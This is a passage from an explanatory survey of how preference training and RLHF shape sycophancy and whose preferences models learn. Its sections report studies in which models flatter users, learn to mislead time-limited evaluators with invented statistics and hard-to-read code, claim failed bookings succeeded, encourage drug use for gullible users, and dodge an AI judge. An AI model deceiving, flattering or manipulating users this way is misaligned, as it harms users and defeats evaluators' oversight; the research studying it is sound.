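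### What optimization did to each kind

Sharma and colleagues then measured sycophancy as optimization increased. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, and tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. They also tracked it in an older 52-billion-parameter assistant trained against a different reward model.

| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
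|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | no decrease reported | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no increase reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

Mimicry fell with best-of-N and rose with reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Best-of-32 allows a KL divergence of at most 2.5, while reinforcement learning often goes much further, and more optimization can reverse the direction of a change. The cause remains unclear because the two tests also started from different models and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts.

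A comparison with a modified reward model gives clearer evidence. The researchers placed a request for honest answers at the start of every conversation that the reward model scored. Best-of-N with this version consistently selected less sycophantic responses from the same samples, so more truthful responses were available that the ordinary reward model had not selected. In a harder test, the researchers told the policy to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. Even a selector that always preferred the truth chose a sycophantic response for about 25% of these misconceptions, compared with about 75% for Claude 2's reward model.

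This comparison isolates the effect of the reward because the candidate responses were the same. The training curves isolate it less well because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. From this, the researchers concluded that earlier training probably contributed to the sycophancy too.

### The dispute over the 2022 curves

People who blame RLHF for sycophancy often cite an earlier graph from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). In the test, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a question with two possible answers. The graph shows how often models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, chose the answer that matched the user's view.

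Larger models agreed with the user more often, with or without RLHF. The effect of RLHF was much less clear. Among models with 22 billion parameters, agreement fell as RLHF continued. At the largest size, the models with RLHF agreed more than the model without it, but agreement showed no particular trend as the amount of RLHF increased. The difference at the largest size is some evidence that RLHF increases agreement, but if RLHF were steadily teaching the model to agree, more of it should have produced more agreement.

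Skeptics also question whether agreement on this test is sycophancy. A pretrained model predicts how a text will continue, and a text that opens with conservative opinions usually continues with more of them. Larger models predict text better, so they would agree more often even if they had never been rewarded for pleasing people.

Later tests of pretrained models gave mixed results. According to Yao and colleagues, one group found sycophancy in Google's pretrained PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and training on instructions increased it. Another researcher reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-trained models clearly agreed with users.

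The older assistant in the table above is one of the models Perez and colleagues tested. In the free-form tests by Sharma and colleagues, its feedback and answer sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning. RLHF can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy in a model even if its agreement with stated opinions shows no trend. The 2022 graph is poor evidence either that RLHF raises sycophancy or that it has no effect.

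### When raters run out of time

Even when raters don't care whether an answer agrees with anyone, they can reward a wrong one because they can't check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version using a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another using a general reward model built from votes on the Arena website. In the other task, programming, evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

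For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. For each task, they judged the models' responses to 250 questions before and after RLHF. They did not know which model had written a response, and they earned more for correct judgments.

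| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong, so an easier set of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

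The evaluators used the full three minutes for both passage models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so they did not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

The model's wrong arguments became more consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators had trouble reading these programs and relied on their own test cases, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to spot.

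A control experiment suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But the programming reward only imitated human checking, and the first reward for the passage task was based on judgements from people who had no time limit. The experiment also did not test how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had an hour.

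Collecting new comparisons might not correct the problem. If the same evaluators labelled the new model's answers, they would accept more wrong ones than before, and a reward model trained on those labels could learn to reward those mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies can also collect feedback from users, who judge answers to their own questions without instructions on how to rate them. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

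OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

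A modest change in the reward mixture can make training increase agreement with a false belief instead of reducing it. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the combined difference is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.06, and training at β = 0.1 reduces the odds of agreement by almost half. If its share rises to 50%, the difference is +0.10, and training makes the odds 2.7 times as high as they were before.

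OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The model's results on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no required test for it. The company released the model because of the users' response. The trial with users measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal that signal's faults.

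The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's checks, but it doesn't isolate user feedback as the cause. OpenAI made several changes at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. A convincing test would retrain the model without the thumbs reward and keep everything else the same, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had put more of the blame on feedback, saying it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

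OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### Targeting the users who reward manipulation

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported a simulation that changed only the feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, and repeated the process for several rounds.

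In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. In another, a booking failed without the user seeing it, and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to support extreme political views. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed similar results.

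Not every real user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users doing so and the other 98% rewarding sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and mostly behaved well with everyone else. It told these users apart by cues in their background descriptions, some of which called them gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

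The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why such a small minority is enough. It sets response probabilities separately for each prompt, so if the prompt reveals what kind of user is present, good ratings for honest advice from the other 98% do not reduce the reward for encouraging this user. A smaller minority gives the model fewer examples to learn from but does not change the best response to that minority. If the prompt contained no such cues, the model would have to treat everyone alike, and the majority's ratings would dominate.

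Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge a response. The exception is raters who write their own prompts, as in Anthropic's dialogue data, since their conversations can reveal things about them.

Two attempted remedies had limited success. Even when ordinary safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. The judge was less likely to detect this tactic.

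The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues. When only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, there was no difference in scores. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger manipulation, and an average over all users would hide it anyway.

In the simulation, feedback clearly caused the behavior, because the same model behaved well before training. But the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real users give such ratings, or whether their messages would reveal that they do. A useful check on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would be to look for groups of users who give their highest ratings to conversations that outside reviewers consider harmful.

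### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the full scores from Yang and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparison, mentioned earlier. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user disputes it with increasingly strong rebuttals. Its questions are mathematical and medical. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues, for which a neutral score is 50%. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as comforting users who are in the wrong or avoiding direct advice. "Examples" means training on example answers. Some final models had further training after the preference stage.

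| Test | Model | Pretrained | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
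| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Later training made these models more sycophantic about opinions and personal matters, but mostly less so about facts. The largest increase after the preference stage was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. That training uses no preference labels, so sycophancy can rise late in training for reasons other than preference labels.

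Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three families, chosen responses matched this pattern more strongly than rejected ones, so the preference data favoured sycophancy, as the theory assumes. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs, and the datasets that matched the pattern most strongly were sets of example answers.

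Pretrained models score high on SycEval, but Yao and colleagues found that such models mostly keep their answers when a user objects. Yao and colleagues objected only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after a multiple-choice answer, while the SycEval rebuttals include arguments and citations, which might persuade a model that ignores simple doubt. Pretrained models also give more garbled replies, so free-form conversations with them are harder to score.

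Yao and colleagues identify another problem with counting changed answers. A model switches only if the user's suggestion outweighs its lead, the log-odds by which it favours its own answer over the suggested one. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 4 will not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, so a trained model can appear less sycophantic just because it is more certain.

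That certainty gave much less protection in conversation. When the user included "I think the answer is X" with the question, trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When the user said it in reply to the model's answer, they switched on 61 to 100%. Preference training made models in the Tülu 3 family less likely to give in to a bare objection, but made OLMo 2 models more likely to. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pattern was similar in models of up to 72 billion, but the researchers tested those only on suggestions included with the question.

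Fewer studies compare AI systems with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. The study compares finished systems, so it can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

Sycophancy scores also depend on how a test words its questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites research in which phrasing a user's claim as a question substantially changed measured sycophancy. Most tests also rely on an AI judge, and few researchers have checked whether people would agree with its judgments. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no research on whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

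## Raters who differ and whose preferences the model learns

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater had unlimited time, because people need different things from the same answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high family incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The rest may need that information to afford college.

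Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it. A benefits only 70% of users, by 1 unit each, and B benefits only the other 30%, by 10 units each. The average benefit across all users is 0.7 units for A and 3.0 for B. But each rater gets one vote per comparison, however much they stand to gain. A wins 70% of the votes, so its score is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. If the policy starts out giving each response half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800, and the policy then gives A more than 99.9% of the time. The average benefit falls from 1.85 units to 0.70.

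Nobody in this example made a mistake, and more votes from the same users would not close the gap. A better algorithm could not work out from the votes which response has the higher average benefit either. If B were worth only 1 unit to the minority, nobody's vote would change, but A would have the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank responses by average benefit if its only data is which response each rater chose.

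Asking raters how much they care would supply the missing information, but they could exaggerate, and one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons give such preferences less weight, which hurts the low-income students but would protect everyone else from a small group that badly wanted something harmful.

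### How pooled votes choose a winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They prove that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The Borda count is also a voting rule, in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them.

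The Borda winner is the response with more votes when there are only two, but with three it can differ from the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its Borda count, the average of the two shares, is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 70% and the reward model scores it highest.

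B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But its win depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. A developer could therefore change the top-scoring response by adding weak alternatives to the comparisons, without changing anyone's opinion. Raters who favor A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 40%.

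The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can score each response independently. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the reward model has to generalize from other prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out that a language model's possible responses, unlike the candidates in an election, are not a short, fixed list. The Borda result predicts what pooling tends to reward better than it predicts the exact score of any response.

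Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does rank responses by average benefit when raters' departures from the average are independent, have the same spread for every response, and follow a distribution that is not too unusual. The grant example breaks the equal-spread condition because users differ much more about B than about A.

### When the minority's answer disappears

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* uses the term preference collapse for cases where training virtually eliminates the minority's preferred response. In its simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the first response. With a penalty, the result depends on the size of the majority. At β = 0.1, a 51:49 split moves a policy that starts at 50/50 only to 60/40, whereas the 70:30 split nearly eliminated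 B.

The paper focuses mainly on a second cause, the tendency described earlier for rare responses to stay rare. This happens even when β = 1 and the reward model matches the votes exactly. If the reference policy explains the grant in 1% of its answers, training at β = 1 lowers that share to 0.4%, although 30% of users want the explanation. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance from the reference policy does not solve this.

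The paper replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y|x), which is larger for less probable responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so a 70:30 vote produces a 70:30 mix of answers. In its pure form, this method also encourages gibberish. It raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, from about 7 to more than 2,300.

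A modified version uses the bonus only for responses to which the reference policy assigns a reasonably high probability. In a test with Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity was somewhat higher than with ordinary RLHF (5.64 against 4.82), and responses were more than twice as long. The remaining mismatch is hard to interpret because the measure compares the probabilities of two exact texts. A long text is usually far less probable than a short one, even if the policy produces both opinions equally often.

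Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested this more directly in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by comparing models' opinions with people's. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the 2023 study found that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether preference training caused the narrowing. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points to experiments suggesting that standard alignment methods may make models less representative of the range of opinion in a population.

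### Who the raters are

Most raters may prefer responses that most users would not, and outsiders can rarely check whether the two groups agree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis showing that reports on major models almost stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

PRISM, the dataset with repeated chatbot scores discussed earlier, records much more about its participants. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* cites it as evidence that preferences about AI responses are subjective and depend on context. PRISM can show that opinions vary, but with an average of 20 people per country, it can't estimate them precisely for most countries.

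The prompts also determine which differences between raters can affect a model. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) classified 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dialogue data by the main value each expressed. Seeking information or knowledge was the main value in 68% of them, and justice and rights in 3%. A reward model trained on this data probably gets few examples of the questions that divide social groups most.

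#### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety filtering.

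Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than differences in average scores. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings.

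The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. The paper describes these effects as 3 to 5 percentage points.

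The choice of raters therefore had a measurable but small effect. A single AI judge applied the same standard to every model, so the scores do not show that one group gave better feedback. If the judge's standard for emotional awareness was closer to that of liberals, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone.

The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

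| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. The amount of data may explain part of the result, because there were 5,475 ratings for each quality, but raters gave identical scores to only about 15% of the 1,761 responses, or roughly 260. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, although it hides who disagreed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using all the ratings than for keeping disagreement visible. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents more people's views.

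#### Reward models and African American Language

A reward model can also serve some groups worse by judging their language less accurately. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 pairs of responses from RewardBench, leaving out programming questions, and translated the prompts and responses from mainstream English into African American Language using grammar and spelling rules.

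All 17 reward models predicted the preferred response less accurately after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a question about a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the response that revealed the PIN in the translated version.

Some of the drop may come from unnatural translations. In an earlier test, students who spoke African American Language gave part of the translation method high marks for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The researchers also assumed that translation wouldn't change which responses people preferred.

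Mire and colleagues then compared the scores that reward models gave equivalent texts in the two varieties. When the texts were machine-translated, every model scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, 11 of the 17 models tended to score African American Language higher, though mostly by small amounts. These texts had no prompt, which may have affected the scores. The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general preference for mainstream English. The study also can't show whether raters caused either effect, because reward models inherit tendencies from the language models they are built on.

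### Four remedies and what they cost

The table applies several rules to the grant example. It assumes that the developer knows how much each group benefits, which ordinary comparisons don't reveal.

| Rule | Share of answers that are A | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.85 |
| Ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
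| Match the votes | 70% | 0.70 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Maximize average benefit | 0% | 0.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 |
| Help the worst-off group most | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Give each group its own answer | depends on user | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.70 |

#### Reweighting raters

If the raters don't resemble the users, a developer can give more weight to labels from underrepresented groups. This requires information about the raters and makes the estimates less precise. Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only 5% of raters. Each of its labels needs a weight of 6, and 1,000 labels become about as informative as 430 from a representative sample. Reweighting can't help when the raters already match the users, as in the grant example, because the majority's preference would still prevail.

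*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a related method that trains separate language models to simulate different communities. Another model then combines their outputs, weighting each by its community's share of the population. The method works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

#### Distributional rewards

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the hidden context was whether a rater had been told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They counted how often the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

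An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Two distributional versions, which predict a range of scores for each response, did so 31% and 32% of the time when the researchers used the average scores. Using the 1st percentile of each range instead lowered the rates to 20% and 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was about 2 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. If the hidden context were the rater's identity, the same rule would avoid responses that any sizeable group strongly disliked, including some that another group needed.

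Zhang and colleagues used distributional rewards to detect pairs of responses on which raters had strong, opposing preferences. Standard reward models scored these divided pairs about as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. On MultiPref, using a small score gap as the sign of a divided pair did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.458. (AUROC is the probability of ranking a divided pair as more divisive than an undivided one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Their distributional model reached 0.615 and predicted preferences just as accurately.

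This is still weak detection, and the model learned from several labels per pair, each recording the strength of the preference. A version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which uses only the winner of each pair, reached 0.549 and predicted preferences correctly 53% of the time. Developers who want to detect when raters disagree therefore probably need to pay for repeated labels on some pairs, though not all.

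#### Protecting the worst-off group

A max-min objective chooses the policy that maximizes the benefit to the worst-served group. In the grant example, that policy gives A 91% of the time, and each group's benefit is 0.91. This is less than a third of the average benefit of always giving B, because the objective does not account for how much the minority would gain.

The result depends on how the developer measures benefit and defines the groups. If the developer scored each group's preferred response 1 and the other 0, the rule would choose A half the time, even if the minority were only 1% of users. The low-income students might also include subgroups with different needs, and treating each as a separate group could change the result again. Ali and colleagues' low agreement scores suggest that broad demographic categories often hide such differences.

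#### Personalization

Personalization does best in the table because neither group has to accept the other's answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a form of steerable pluralism, in which the context determines whose perspective a model adopts. But the developer needs to know what each user wants, and may have little feedback from any one person. If the developer guesses from demographics, a student who needs the grant information but resembles the majority could miss out on it.

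Personalization can also make sycophancy and manipulation easier. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, for example, the model singled out the users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Limiting personalization to choices such as length or technical level would avoid some of this risk, and many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were about those choices. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on reward models for diverse preferences had relied on simulated disagreements as of 2025. Good results in those tests may not carry over to real users.

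### Whether to average, preserve or settle disagreement

Averaging makes sense when disagreement comes from carelessness or when one answer is correct. If 30% of raters believe a false claim about a medicine, a model that repeated the claim in 30% of its answers would reflect the split among raters but mislead its users. Averaging can also find an acceptable compromise on matters of taste, as response B may have been in the three-response example.

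Xu and colleagues argue that preserving legitimate differences among raters is valuable whether or not it improves a model's performance. They recommend publishing each rater's labels and choosing raters to reflect the intended users, and acknowledge that this costs more. When only one decision is possible, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote but also record dissenting opinions.

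*Hidden Consensus*, from June 2026, objects to pooling on different grounds, because a response can lose and still be acceptable to most people. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, 1957 is correct for the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 is the year Malaysia was formed. A forced choice between these answers produces a winner even if every rater accepts both. Recruiting more diverse raters would not fix this, because their votes would still produce a single winner.

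To test how often this happens, the researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters.

That percentage is little evidence of a hidden consensus behind particular responses. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses, so if their decisions had been independent, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition by chance. The result does show that they found most responses acceptable. The study also did not train a reward model. Such a model would score two equally popular responses the same, so neither would disappear, but if one were slightly more popular, strong optimization could enlarge its lead and make the other disappear.

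A model can preserve alternatives in several ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. For the independence question, giving both dates with a short explanation would satisfy almost everyone. In the grant example, one sentence about financial aid might give the minority most of the benefit while making the answer only slightly worse for the majority. Matching the distribution of views would do worse, because each student would get the answer they need only some of the time.

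A developer can't accommodate every view when some raters want the model to refuse a request and others want it to comply. A stated rule, such as refusing whenever a certain share of raters object, lets people see and challenge the choice. But someone still has to write the rule, and Ali and colleagues worry that fixed principles chosen by a few developers may exclude other views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* counters that every method of learning from preferences already contains a rule for combining them. On that view, pooling votes is no more neutral than writing down a rule, and is harder for outsiders to examine.

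Developers who adopt such a rule may also see their models score worse on standard tests. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. They then examined the 50 prompts that their reward model ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In the 21 cases where some responses complied and others refused, the benchmark's AI judge always preferred complying. Responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests, so that models are not marked down for following a consistent policy where people disagree.
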